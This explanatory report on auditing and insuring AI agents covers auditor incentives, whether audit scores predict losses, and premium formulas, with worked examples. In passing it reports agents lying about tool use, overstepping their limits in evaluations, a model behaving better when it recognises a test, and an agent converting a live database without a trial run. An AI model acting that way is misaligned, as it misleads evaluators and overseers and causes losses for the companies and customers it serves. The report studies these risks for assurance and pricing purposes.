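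The outside firm in each certification has a limited role. Schellman, for example, collects evidence and writes the report but does not test the agent. Schellman advertises that it has no conflicts of interest because it never works as a consultant. This keeps it from judging its own advice, but the vendor still chooses its auditor, and Zeltser warns that competition for repeat business can affect how closely an auditor looks at the evidence. Promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used security report for service companies.

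The closest precedent Zeltser gives is the credit rating business, in which companies that sell bonds pay the agencies that rate them. An agency that gave honest but low ratings risked losing clients to a more generous rival, and this contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes AIUC's own standard as modelled partly on Moody's ratings. The comparison is imperfect, because AIUC does all the outside testing that counts towards an AIUC-1 certificate. A vendor can look for a lenient auditor, but would have to switch to another standard to look for a lenient tester.

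AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. Rating agencies, by contrast, did not have to pay when highly rated bonds defaulted. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance can align incentives, just as cheaper car insurance rewards airbags. According to the notes to a GRC Engineer podcast interview with the other co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, insurance through Lloyd's of London changes the incentives of the whole audit market.

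The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from a company that sells AI security testing, cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It works as an underwriting agent, designing the policies, setting prices and signing up clients, while a licensed insurer issues the policies and pays the claims. The guide names Beazley as one such insurer. AIUC keeps a commission on the premiums, which may include an extra payment when claims are low. TBPN Digest also says traditional insurers backed the first policy, for the voice-agent company ElevenLabs.

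AIUC's commission terms aren't public, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose its clients pay $10 million a year in premiums, and AIUC keeps 20%, plus 5% if the loss ratio stays below 60%. If AIUC certifies too many weak agents and claims rise from $5 million to $9 million, the insurer pays $4 million more, while AIUC loses its $500,000 bonus but keeps its $2 million basic commission. AIUC has a reason to avoid certifying weak agents, but the insurer has a much stronger one.

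AIUC's incentive to audit carefully grows stronger over several years, because insurers that keep losing money on its clients can stop backing the policies, and AIUC would then lose the whole commission. But certification fees arrive immediately and claims may take years, which tempts a young company to grow first. Rating agencies also had a long-term reputation to protect, and they still inflated ratings.

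The reply doesn't apply to certified agents without insurance. Vendors can buy the certificate alone, and AIUC loses no commission if it wrongly passes such an agent and the agent causes harm. Even for an insured agent, only harms that lead to claims affect AIUC's income. A buyer could ask the vendor whether an insurer covers the certified agent, for how much, and whether that insurer ran its own tests. An insurer that has examined the agent and put its own money at risk gives better evidence than AIUC's promise to be strict.

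AIUC advises banks to separate roles more strictly than it does itself. It told the Financial Stability Board that people independent of development should review high-risk AI systems, and that banks should use outside assessors when they lack enough independence internally. By that standard, a bank could reasonably ask for someone other than AIUC to retest an agent whose safeguards AIUC's staff had helped repair.

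### A trial of who pays the auditor

The best evidence on client-paid auditing comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, much as a vendor does with AIUC-1.

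The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, and the rest kept the old one. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random
- a central fund paid each auditor a flat fee, set high enough to cover proper measurement
- independent engineers revisited a random sample of the plants to check the auditors' readings
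- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in their emissions. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

A pass was therefore almost no evidence that a plant met the limit. About 41% of the plants met it and 93% passed, so at most 44% of the plants that passed were within the limit, barely more than the 41% among all plants.

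Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the heaviest polluters.

We can't tell from the Gujarat trial which change mattered most, because the treated plants received random assignment of auditors, central payment and checks together. The trial took place in one state, under a regulator that could punish violators, and concerned physical measurements with a fixed legal limit. An audit firm with an international reputation may also have more to lose from a false report than a local pollution auditor. No one has run a comparable trial with AI auditors, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The incentive is similar, though, and leniency may be harder to detect in AI audits. Anyone with the Gujarat data could see readings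 bunched below the limit, but AIUC-1 has no published pass mark, and vendors rarely publish their scores.

### Overseeing the auditors

Most proposed remedies change who pays the auditor or add someone to check the auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between AI companies and audit firms. Disclosure is easy, and if AIUC published its commission terms, buyers could judge its reply without guessing. Waiting periods are harder to introduce, because the field has only a few dozen organisations and draws many of its experts from the companies they would audit. AIUC's founding team, for example, includes people from Anthropic and METR.

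Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Gujarat could impose such a model because its audits were compulsory. AIUC-1 is voluntary, so a vendor that disliked its assigned auditor could go without a certificate. An insurer could take the regulator's place by choosing the auditor, paying the fee and adding the cost to the premium. Because it pays the claims, it would want to know about flaws. It might still neglect harms that its policy excludes, and a vendor could move to an insurer with looser requirements.

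Accreditation is meant to keep out incompetent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting frontier AI auditors in several tiers, with endorsements for specialities such as security. Demanding entry requirements could exclude small research groups, which do much of the current testing. Accreditation does little to prevent dishonest reporting, since the auditors in Gujarat had official approval too.

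Another proposal is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US nonprofit that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. It could read METR's full 100-page report and tell the public whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions, without revealing that evidence. thezvi would go further and have Congress subpoena the material.

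Inspections don't guarantee good audits. The PCAOB's staff found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. An equivalent board for AI would have to compete with auditors for the few people who understand model testing. It would also give more people access to developers' secrets.

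Someone must also decide what a competent audit involves. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that one-off standards are inadequate, and potentially harmful, because AI changes faster than the standards do. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods. The board could take over writing the standard from AIUC, leaving AIUC to test or to insure. It would probably revise its rules more slowly than AIUC, which updates its standard every quarter, and companies under audit would lobby it for easier requirements.

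Random rechecks, as in Gujarat, could be cheaper for AI agents than for factories because nobody has to visit a site to take readings. Suppose a tester reports two wrong refunds in 1,000 conversations, and a second laboratory runs 300 fresh conversations of the same kinds on the same agent. If the report is right, the laboratory should find about one wrong refund or none. If the true rate is 2%, it should find about six. An accurate report would lead to six or more in fewer than one in 20,000 rechecks. The vendor would have to keep the audited version available until the recheck, and the laboratory would need the tester's scoring rules. Someone other than the vendor and the tester would have to pay for the recheck.

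## Do good audit results go with fewer losses later?

A second laboratory can confirm that the retailer's agent wrongly paid two refunds in 1,000 test conversations. The retailer and its insurer also want to know whether agents that make fewer such errors in testing later cause fewer losses. That depends on the audit's predictive validity, the degree to which its results predict later outcomes such as incidents or losses.

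### The study that would settle the matter

A researcher could study several hundred refund agents. An outside tester would score each one before launch and deposit the scores with a third party so that nobody could revise them. The retailers would then deploy all the agents, including those that scored badly. After a year, the researcher would divide each agent's incidents by the number of conversations it handled and check whether agents with better scores had lower incident rates.

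The study needs to include agents that failed the audit. If the researcher followed only certified agents, their scores might be so similar that even a good test would appear to predict nothing. The study also needs to record how many conversations each agent has, because a busy agent will have more incidents than a quiet one of the same quality.

The number of agents a study needs depends on how rare the incidents are. *AgentStripes* (2026), which presents a scale for rating the maturity of AI agents, treats a rank correlation of 0.3 between score and failure rate as the smallest worth finding. At 0 the scores would give no information about failures, and at 1 they would rank the agents perfectly. A researcher would need about 85 agents for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Studying expensive incidents takes far more agents. If 4% of low-scoring agents and 2% of high-scoring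 ones lead to an insurance claim in a year, the researcher would need about 1,140 agents in each group for the same chance of detecting the difference.

A search of the research literature and the web in late 2026 found no study of whether agents with better audit results cause fewer losses later, and none that compared audited agents with unaudited ones. An insurer or a developer may have run one privately. *AgentStripes* plans a similar study, with the hypothesis that higher-scoring agents fail less often when testers deliberately break their tools and network connections. Nobody has tested that hypothesis yet, and a positive result would link one test to another, not to customers' losses. Trout and colleagues list "which evaluation methods are most predictive" among the things insurers still have to learn from early audits. This is a significant concession because AIUC sells such audits.

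Researchers can't easily assemble the study from existing records either. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviewed 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations of agents from January 2025 to September 2026. It treats an agent's work as a series of attempts, each ending in approved completion, a safe stop such as handing over to an employee, an action outside the agent's limits, or another try. Of the evaluations, 87 recorded whether agents overstepped their limits or broke the task's rules, but only 20 also counted safe stops as a separate outcome. None published everything needed to estimate how the risk builds up over repeated attempts.

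A test score may not carry over to live use if the test allowed fewer attempts. Suppose two refund agents each overstep in 9% of test runs when the tester cuts every run off after ten attempts. On each attempt, the first agent has a 1% chance of finishing properly and a 1% chance of overstepping, and otherwise it tries again. The second has a 50% chance of ending the run on each attempt, nearly always properly, so almost all its runs end before the cut-off. If the retailer allows 50 attempts in live use, the first agent will overstep in 32% of runs and the second still in 9%.

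Incidents also depend on the company's own software. In 20 of the 22 incident reports, the environment let the forbidden action take effect. Bouke therefore separates the chance that an agent tries something forbidden from the chance that the attempt succeeds. If an agent tries to refund the wrong card in 1% of conversations and the payment software blocks 99% of those attempts, the retailer has one bad refund in 10,000 conversations. A second retailer using the same agent, with software that blocks none of the attempts, has 100 in 10,000. An audit score for the agent alone would predict losses poorly across the two retailers.

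### Forecasts that someone has checked

The closest direct tests of predictive validity compare forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with its later behaviour in use. Williams and colleagues made such forecasts by replaying old conversations with a new model, but for GPT-5.4 this did not clearly improve on assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. Similarly, an insurer already knows an agent's sector and how many conversations it handles, so an audit score is useful only if it improves on a forecast made from those facts.

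Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked more closely at replay with the public WildChat conversations, which an outside auditor could also use, across five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the rate in real use. That range is too wide to help much in setting a budget, but the forecasts did distinguish common failures from rare ones. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers also ranked the models by forecast rate and by real rate, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57.

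Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for behaviour connected with agents, such as lying about the use of tools, as for other categories. In about two-thirds of the WildChat sample, the user wrote only one or two messages. An auditor of a refund agent would be relying on the least accurate kind of forecast.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several developers by how often a grader found any fault in their WildChat replies. This ranking put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order as a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. The agreement is not evidence that the tests predict harm. Sheahan and Carroll say one possible explanation is that both tests measure the same common faults, such as refusing too little or inventing facts.

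*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) describes a check on an agent's work rather than its conversations. A simulated agent learned from the first 80% of the cases in a log of business records, in date order, and then handled the remaining 20%. At one setting, it was forecast to get 67.5% of its unsupervised steps right, and it got 63.7% right. The forecast was fairly accurate, but the agent was simulated, the records came from a single log, and there were no customers to adapt to the agent.

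The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broader review, is less encouraging and concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. A benchmark is cruder than an audit of one configured agent, so this evidence counts more against relying on general test scores than against audits.

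### AIUC's index of incidents against usage

AIUC has tried to find out whether AI incidents are growing more slowly than AI use. Its index, in an appendix to the report by Trout and colleagues, covers 2023 to 2025 and is meant as an AI counterpart to road deaths per mile driven. AIUC set each data series to 1 in 2023, then averaged the series into one index of incidents and one of usage.

| Series | Index | Weaknesses the analysts point out |
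|---|---|---|
| Reports in the public AI Incident Database | Incidents | Depends on press coverage and volunteers; probably misses a growing share |
| OpenAI's disclosures, such as content it removed | Incidents | Include harms that OpenAI prevented |
| Anthropic's disclosures, such as accounts it banned | Incidents | No 2023 figure for banned accounts |
| Lawsuits over generative AI | Incidents | Mostly American; allegations, not proven harm |
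| Users of ChatGPT and of Gemini (two series) | Usage | Mostly consumers; no measure of how much each person uses |
| Daily ChatGPT messages | Usage | No 2023 figure |
| Tokens (pieces of text) that models process | Usage | Models that reason at length inflate the count |
| Companies' spending on access to models, counted twice | Usage | Leaves out models that companies run themselves |

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. The analysts then recalculated the ratio with one or two series removed, in 45 combinations, and it fell in 44 of them. The combination in which it did not fall included only the developers' own disclosures, which have gaps in 2023.

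That check guards against one unusual series, but not against biases that several series share. Missing incidents and inflated token counts both make the fall look steeper. Counting prevented harms probably makes it look shallower, because companies detect more harms as they spend more on detection. Only one of the analysts' comparisons uses incidents and usage from the same company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by only about an eighth.

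Trout and colleagues call the result directional and say that three annual figures cannot establish a statistically significant trend. AIUC has an interest in showing that AI is becoming insurable, but it reports these weaknesses at length. Trout and colleagues also caution that the ratio does not measure the absolute level of risk or the spread of losses. If incidents per unit of use fell by 80% while the average incident became ten times as expensive, the expected loss per use would double.

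The index cannot show whether audits help, because none of its series separates audited systems from unaudited ones. AIUC also authorised its first outside auditor only in February 2026, after the period the index covers. The ratio could fall without any system becoming safer, if people shift towards products that cause fewer incidents. Suppose companion chatbots cause ten incidents per million uses and email assistants cause one. If companion chatbots go from half of all use to a tenth, and email assistants make up the rest, the overall rate falls from 5.5 to 1.9 per million.

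### Prediction, improvement and selection

Older industries have longer records of inspections and losses, but a link between the two can arise in several ways. Suppose that 2 in every 100 certified agents lead to a claim each year, compared with 4 in every 100 uncertified ones. The auditors may have been good at telling which agents would fail. The audits may have pushed companies to fix faults. Or the companies that sought certificates may have been careful ones that would have had few claims anyway.

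An insurer can use the certificate to choose customers in any of these cases, but a regulator who wants to make certificates compulsory needs to know the cause. If careful companies were just more likely to volunteer, making everyone take part would add cost and prevent no losses. A randomised trial can separate these effects, as the Gujarat pollution trial did for different ways of hiring auditors. The evidence from insurance, however, consists almost entirely of comparisons over time or between companies that chose for themselves whether to take part.

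### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison because it also covers software attacked by people who adapt. Insurers first relied on questionnaires, which asked, for example, whether a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Trout and colleagues report that applicants often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and that an annual form soon goes out of date. Over the past decade insurers have added "outside-in" scans, which assess a company's security in minutes without entering its systems. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that choosing customers better could cut insurers' loss ratios by 16%. If that is right, inspection can predict cyber losses even when it improves nobody's security, but the 16% is a possible gain, not a recorded one.

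Trout and colleagues also compare the results of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups from 2018 to 2024. The quarter of groups with the lowest loss ratios consistently did more than 20% better than the market. The gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when there was a surge in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. They take these results as a sign that careful underwriting and security advice reduce claims.

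The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because it groups insurers by their loss ratios, the result it is meant to explain. If all 20 groups were equally skilled and their loss ratios varied only by luck, with a standard deviation of 25 points, the best five would still beat the worst five by about 60 points in a typical year. A surge in ransomware would make luck matter more and widen the gap. The evidence would be better if the same insurers came out ahead year after year, but averages for each quarter of the insurers can't show that. Trout and colleagues do name two specialists with low reported loss ratios, Corvus and Beazley, that combine insurance with extensive security services.

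Prices affect loss ratios too. If an insurer with a loss ratio of 60% raises the same customers' premiums by half, the ratio falls to 40% even if it prevents no attacks. The gap between the best and worst insurers narrowed after premiums rose. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain such large differences, which is plausible, but they don't separate the effect of pricing from the effect of preventing attacks.

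### Do cyber insurers make companies safer?

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt it. The sceptical works they cite include Wolff's book *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022) and Adriko and Nurse's 2024 study of insurers' application forms. One reason for doubt is that a company is more likely to pay a ransom if its insurer will cover it, which makes attacks more profitable. Suppose attackers demand $500,000 and 20% of victims pay, so an average attack brings in $100,000. If insurance raises the share who pay to 40%, the average rises to $200,000, and more criminals will find attacks worthwhile.

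Insurers also have less reason to prevent losses they don't cover, and Trout and colleagues report that cyber policies cover only 28% of the losses in an average breach at an insured company. Competition further weakens insurers' security requirements, because a customer who dislikes one can find an insurer without it. Trout and colleagues believe that earlier agreement on minimum controls such as multi-factor authentication could have blunted the ransomware surge. If so, insurers failed to require a useful safeguard in time even though they had an incentive to.

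In reply, Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses from the insurer Allianz. Losses to insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. This large difference is consistent with insurers' requirements reducing losses. But companies that buy cyber insurance may have been more careful to begin with, and insurers turn away some of the riskiest applicants, so the figures can't show how much of the difference came from the requirements.

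Both sides could be right. Required controls could make each insured company harder to attack, while ransom payments could make attacks more common for everyone. A comparison of insured and uninsured companies would miss the second effect because it falls on both groups.

### Fire scores and crash ratings

US property insurers use the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which scores communities from 0 to 105.5 on their fire service, emergency communications and water supply. A similar schedule uses over 1,200 data points to grade how well communities adopt and enforce building codes. Better fire scores lead to lower premiums. Trout and colleagues argue that these discounts exist because the schedules work, and cite an estimate that each dollar spent on adopting updated building codes saves $11.

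That estimate is good evidence that following the codes prevents damage. It doesn't show whether the scores predict damage, since a community could score well on enforcement and still have old houses. A fire score also describes the whole community, so it is the same for a careful homeowner and a careless one. Tests of a foundation model have a similar limit.

Crash ratings describe the product itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded by US insurers, crashes new cars into barriers and publishes ratings. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of this drop to design changes that the ratings prompted. Manufacturers had a reason to respond because buyers could compare scores. This is evidence that cars became safer, but it does not by itself show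 that a higher-rated car is safer than a lower-rated one of the same year.

A crash test measures what happens to occupants in a collision, not how often drivers collide, and red teaming is similar in that respect. The institute has also made its tests harder over time, and a newer side-impact test hits cars 82% harder, so good ratings from different decades aren't equivalent. Similarly, AIUC-1 certificates from different releases rest on different checks.

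### Anaesthesia and nuclear power

After malpractice premiums in anaesthesia rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, which collects confidential claims, looks for causes and turns the findings into recommended practice. Insurers cut premiums for those who adopted the recommendations. Patient deaths fell from one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

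Trout and colleagues write that observers widely regard the project and similar efforts by insurers as a major cause. The timing fits, but there was no comparison group, and drugs, equipment and training could have improved in the same decades. The share of claims is also a poor measure of danger, since it would fall if patients made more minor claims. The project's most useful lesson for AI auditors is its method of checking safety rules against actual injuries. Nobody has published a similar comparison of AIUC-1's requirements with claims involving certified agents.

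The nuclear industry offers the most direct test of a forecast. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious reactor accident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). A US government report estimated one in 20,000. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' estimate implies an accident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude, according to Trout and colleagues, who draw on an earlier paper by Trout.

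The insurers' one-in-400 estimate was impressively accurate for the industry as a whole, given how little accident data they had. It is no evidence, however, that inspectors could rank individual plants by risk. An insurer that covers the whole industry can manage with an accurate average, but the retailer choosing between two agents needs to know which is riskier.

Inspection of nuclear plants became more systematic after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Plant operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which accredits training, sends experts from other plants to inspect, and pools incident reports. The operators' mutual insurer gave discounts for good findings. Accidents such as partial core melts then became much rarer. Inspection probably contributed, because inspectors knew the work and operators shared the cost of one another's accidents. But regulators and plant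 designers were also responding to Three Mile Island.

Certification has failed to predict harm where inspectors had reasons to pass everyone, as with Gujarat's pollution auditors and the credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Similar failures could happen even with an excellent test, because the cause was how the inspectors were paid.

### What made inspection informative

Inspectors have time to learn about a hazard when it changes slowly. Carmakers sell a model for years in nearly identical form, and a collision follows the same physics in the laboratory as on the road. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of development, use and learning takes about ten years for cars, 50 for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents. They present the short cycle as an advantage because companies can learn from failures sooner, but it also makes claims records go out of date sooner.

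Comparable units also help. A hundred thousand cars of one model are close to a hundred thousand repetitions of the same test. Refund agents differ in their prompts, policies and tools, but many share an AI model, so they can fail together. Suppose 1,000 agents are split evenly across three models, and outcomes on the same model have a correlation of 0.05. By the design-effect formula, they give about as much information about the average failure rate as 57 independent agents. Comparing agents that use the same model avoids this problem, but a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

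Pooled claims were central in anaesthesia and nuclear power, but largely missing from cyber insurance until 2021, when several large insurers formed a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView. For AI, developers and the companies that use agents keep detailed logs of their own failures, while public databases cover many companies but rarely give the cost of an incident. Agents also fail by returning plausible wrong answers instead of crashing, so some losses never become claims. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database with common categories. They argue that AI companies have less to hide than victims of hacking, because disclosing how often a model makes false statements neither helps attackers nor exposes customers. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI companies, insurers and philanthropists fund public analysis of audit quality, which could include checking audit results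 against such a database.

Evidence about ordinary mistakes could come quickly. Suppose 85 retailers had their agents scored before launch under the same rules, and each then checked 500 random conversations a week. After three months, a retailer whose agent made six wrong refunds per 1,000 conversations would have found about 39, and one whose agent made twice as many would have found about 78. That is enough to tell the two agents apart and to check whether the scores ranked them correctly. If a leak of the whole customer database happens once in 10 million conversations, the 85 agents together would probably have had one or two leaks in that time, too few to tell whether the scores predicted them.

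## Can audit results set the price of insurance?

An insurer that covers the retailer's agent has to fix the premium before the year starts. It has no claims on this agent yet, and nobody has shown that audit scores predict losses. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for AIUC, argue that audits can still supply much of what the insurer needs. They give a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

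The expected loss is the cost of an incident (severity) times the chance of an incident per use of the agent (probability) times the number of uses (exposure). The next two terms adjust the price for the agent's design and industry. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for accumulation risk, the chance that one fault causes losses for many customers at once. The division adds the profit, so with a 20% margin, costs of $80,000 become a premium of $100,000.

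The formula has no separate term for the insurer's staff, brokers' commissions or the cost of holding capital in case claims exceed premiums. Together these can be more than the profit. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates companies buying cover for AI, uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95 to allow for expenses and capital as well as expected and unusually bad losses. The multiplier is an assumption of the simulation, but it illustrates how far a premium can be from the expected loss.

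### What an audit adds to each term

| Term | What an audit can supply | What the insurer needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Software limits on losses; the worst failure a red team found | Costs of past incidents |
| Probability | Failure rate in a performance evaluation | The share of failures that lead to claims |
| Exposure | Very little | Records of how much customers use the agent |
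| System specification | Confirmation of safeguards, permissions and approval steps | Evidence of how much each one reduces losses |
| Sector | The use that the tests covered | Claims and legal rules in that industry |
| Accumulation loading | The model, its version, its host and any backup | A count of other customers who depend on them |

Few insurers have records of what AI incidents cost, but Trout and colleagues point out that insurers can use figures from similar incidents without AI. If an AI agent reveals a customer's address, the legal bill should be much the same as if an employee had done it. Trout and colleagues also write that red teaming sets an upper bound on severity, but it can only establish a minimum. A refund cap in the payment software is a better way to set an upper bound.

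Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's revenue or staff numbers, which are a poor guide to how much work an agent does. Trout and colleagues propose that model suppliers report usage directly, as trackers in commercial vehicles report driving. They say data from AIUC's partners shows that usage typically changes sharply when a company moves from a pilot to full production. An insurer that priced for a pilot of 100,000 conversations and ended up covering a million would have charged for a tenth of the expected loss.

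An insurer can also count a safeguard twice. If the auditor tested the agent with its filters switched on, the measured failure rate already includes their benefit, and a further discount for them would make the premium too low. The system specification term works better for features that ordinary tests can't measure, such as a database permission that limits the size of a rare leak.

### A premium from two errors

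Suppose the retailer's agent now handles a million conversations a year. The retailer covers the cost of wrong refunds itself and wants insurance for harm to customers, such as leaked addresses or dangerous advice about a product. In 5,000 representative test conversations, the auditor finds two such errors, a rate of 0.04%. The insurer assumes that one error in 100 becomes a claim and that a claim costs $5,000 on average. It therefore expects 400 errors, four claims and $20,000 in losses a year.

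Two errors are very little evidence. The 95% range for the true error rate is about 0.005% to 0.14%, so the expected loss could be anywhere from about $2,400 to $72,000. If the insurer starts from an expected loss of $20,000, adds 50% for accumulation, makes no other adjustments and wants a 20% margin, it charges $20,000 × 1.5 ÷ 0.8 = $37,500. That premium would cover about half the expected claims if the true rate were at the top of the range, and would be more than 15 times the retailer's expected loss if it were at the bottom. An insurer that priced for the top of the range would charge $135,000, and the retailer might well go without insurance.

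Claims data would narrow the range. Since one error in 100 becomes a claim, a year with a million conversations gives as much evidence about the error rate as 10,000 more tests. The table assumes that claims arrive exactly as forecast and that the agent and its customers stay the same.

| Evidence | 95% range for the expected loss |
|---|---|
| 5,000 tests, two errors | $2,400 to $72,000 |
| The tests and one year with four claims | $7,300 to $43,500 |
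| The tests and three years with 12 claims | $10,900 to $33,600 |
| The tests and one year of 100 identical agents with 400 claims | $18,100 to $22,100 |

More testing would also narrow the range. With 50,000 tests and 20 errors, it would be $12,200 to $30,900, slightly narrower than after three years of claims. But tests can't check the insurer's other two assumptions. If one error in 20 became a claim, the expected loss would be $100,000, which is outside the range calculated from the tests. The insurer would find this out within a year, when about 20 claims arrived instead of four.

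The average cost of a claim takes longer to learn than the number of claims a year. Suppose one claim in 500 costs $2 million because a customer is badly injured after following the agent's advice. Such claims would raise the average cost from $5,000 to about $9,000. With four claims a year, the expected annual loss would rise to about $36,000, but the insurer would see one such injury in about 125 years of covering this retailer. If it covered 100 similar agents, it would see one about every 15 months.

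### Fresh tests or old claims

Insurance claims may come from agents that companies have since retired. Trout and colleagues also prefer test data because it covers a particular system, whereas industry-wide claims average over agents that may fail at very different rates.

Cyber insurance gives some support to both points. Early cyber insurers had no useful claims record. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) quotes Ty Sagalow, who worked on the first policies at the insurer AIG. His team assumed that an attack that took a website offline would cost a company about as much income as a fire, asked technology executives how often such attacks might happen and how long they might last, and arrived at what he called "a complete guess". Later insurers borrowed prices from competitors or from other kinds of insurance. *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Schneier, 2017) reproduces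 the summary of a study of insurers' pricing schedules, which found that many insurers charged a simple flat rate based on expected loss and only the more sophisticated ones took account of a customer's security controls.

Cyber insurers had a claims record, but prices that had been profitable for years became far too low when the attacks changed. According to figures that Woods and Wolff compiled from US regulators' reports, AIG's loss ratio on cyber policies rose from 36% in 2018 to 131% in 2021, after ransomware had become the largest source of losses.

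Test data has the same weaknesses as the tests that produced it. The test conversations may differ from real ones, the model may behave better when it recognises a test, and the retailer may change the agent a week later. A premium that depends on a score also gives companies a reason to prepare for the test. Claims can arrive late, and some harms never lead to claims, but claims record the losses that the insurer wants to predict.

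A fresh test gives a more accurate price than an old claims record if its error is smaller. If an agent's rate of claims halves every year, a record from two years ago overstates the current rate fourfold. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rate, so a test could be more or less accurate than that record. For behaviour connected with tools, such as lying about having used one, forecasts from public chats were much less accurate, so old claims may be the better guide.

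Insurers can also use claims to correct their test-based forecasts. If an insurer's tests predict 200 claims across 50 agents and 500 arrive, it can multiply its next forecasts by 2.5. That correction might stay useful after the agents' models change, since the gap between predicted and actual claims may come mostly from the method of testing. Nobody has shown that such corrections are stable, and changing the tests would require a new correction.

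### Pricing each task from its record

The most detailed proposal for pricing agents from evidence about their behaviour is by Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. They argue that an insurer should not set one price for a product such as a refund agent. The same action can be harmless in one company and ruinous in another, so they insure a single monitored task, which they define by the customer, the kind of task and the trace. A trace is the record of the agent's messages and tool calls. Their formula for the expected claim on a task is:

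L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the chance of a loss, v is how strongly the trace links the loss to the agent (from 0 to 1), and ρ is the share of each loss that the customer bears. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible (the amount the customer pays first), and C is the most the insurer will pay. E is the average over possible loss sizes.

Suppose a task has a 2% chance of causing a loss, which is $1,000 four times out of five and $12,000 otherwise. A $2,000 deductible covers all of the small loss and leaves $10,000 of the large one, an average of $2,000 per loss. If v is 0.9 and the customer pays 10% of the amount above the deductible, the insurer's expected claim is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $32.40.

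To estimate p, Xu and colleagues score every action in the trace. The most important rating is irreversibility, which is 0 for reading a file, 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion. They multiply it by a weighted sum of four other ratings, so an action that changes nothing scores 0. The four ratings are how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent is, when the action comes in the task, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused any harm. The task's score is 60% of the average over all actions plus 40% of the average over the riskiest ones. A fixed curve converts this score into a probability.

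In one example, an agent repairs code and then converts a company's live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions change nothing, and nearly all the risk comes from the conversion. The method gives a 22.1% chance of a loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324, which is the sum of 1.05 times the expected loss, 0.3 times the average loss in the worst 5% of cases ($18,327), and $50 for administration.

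That price is sensitive to how many actions count as the riskiest part of the trace. The example counts only one of its ten actions, but the paper's simulation settings use the riskiest fifth, which would be two. With two, the chance of a loss falls to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

### How accurate is the trace-based price?

Xu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated portfolio, with five runs of 5,000 tasks each. A single price for every user of the product was wrong by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for the method's trace-based price. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, and companies using agents for financial work received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000.

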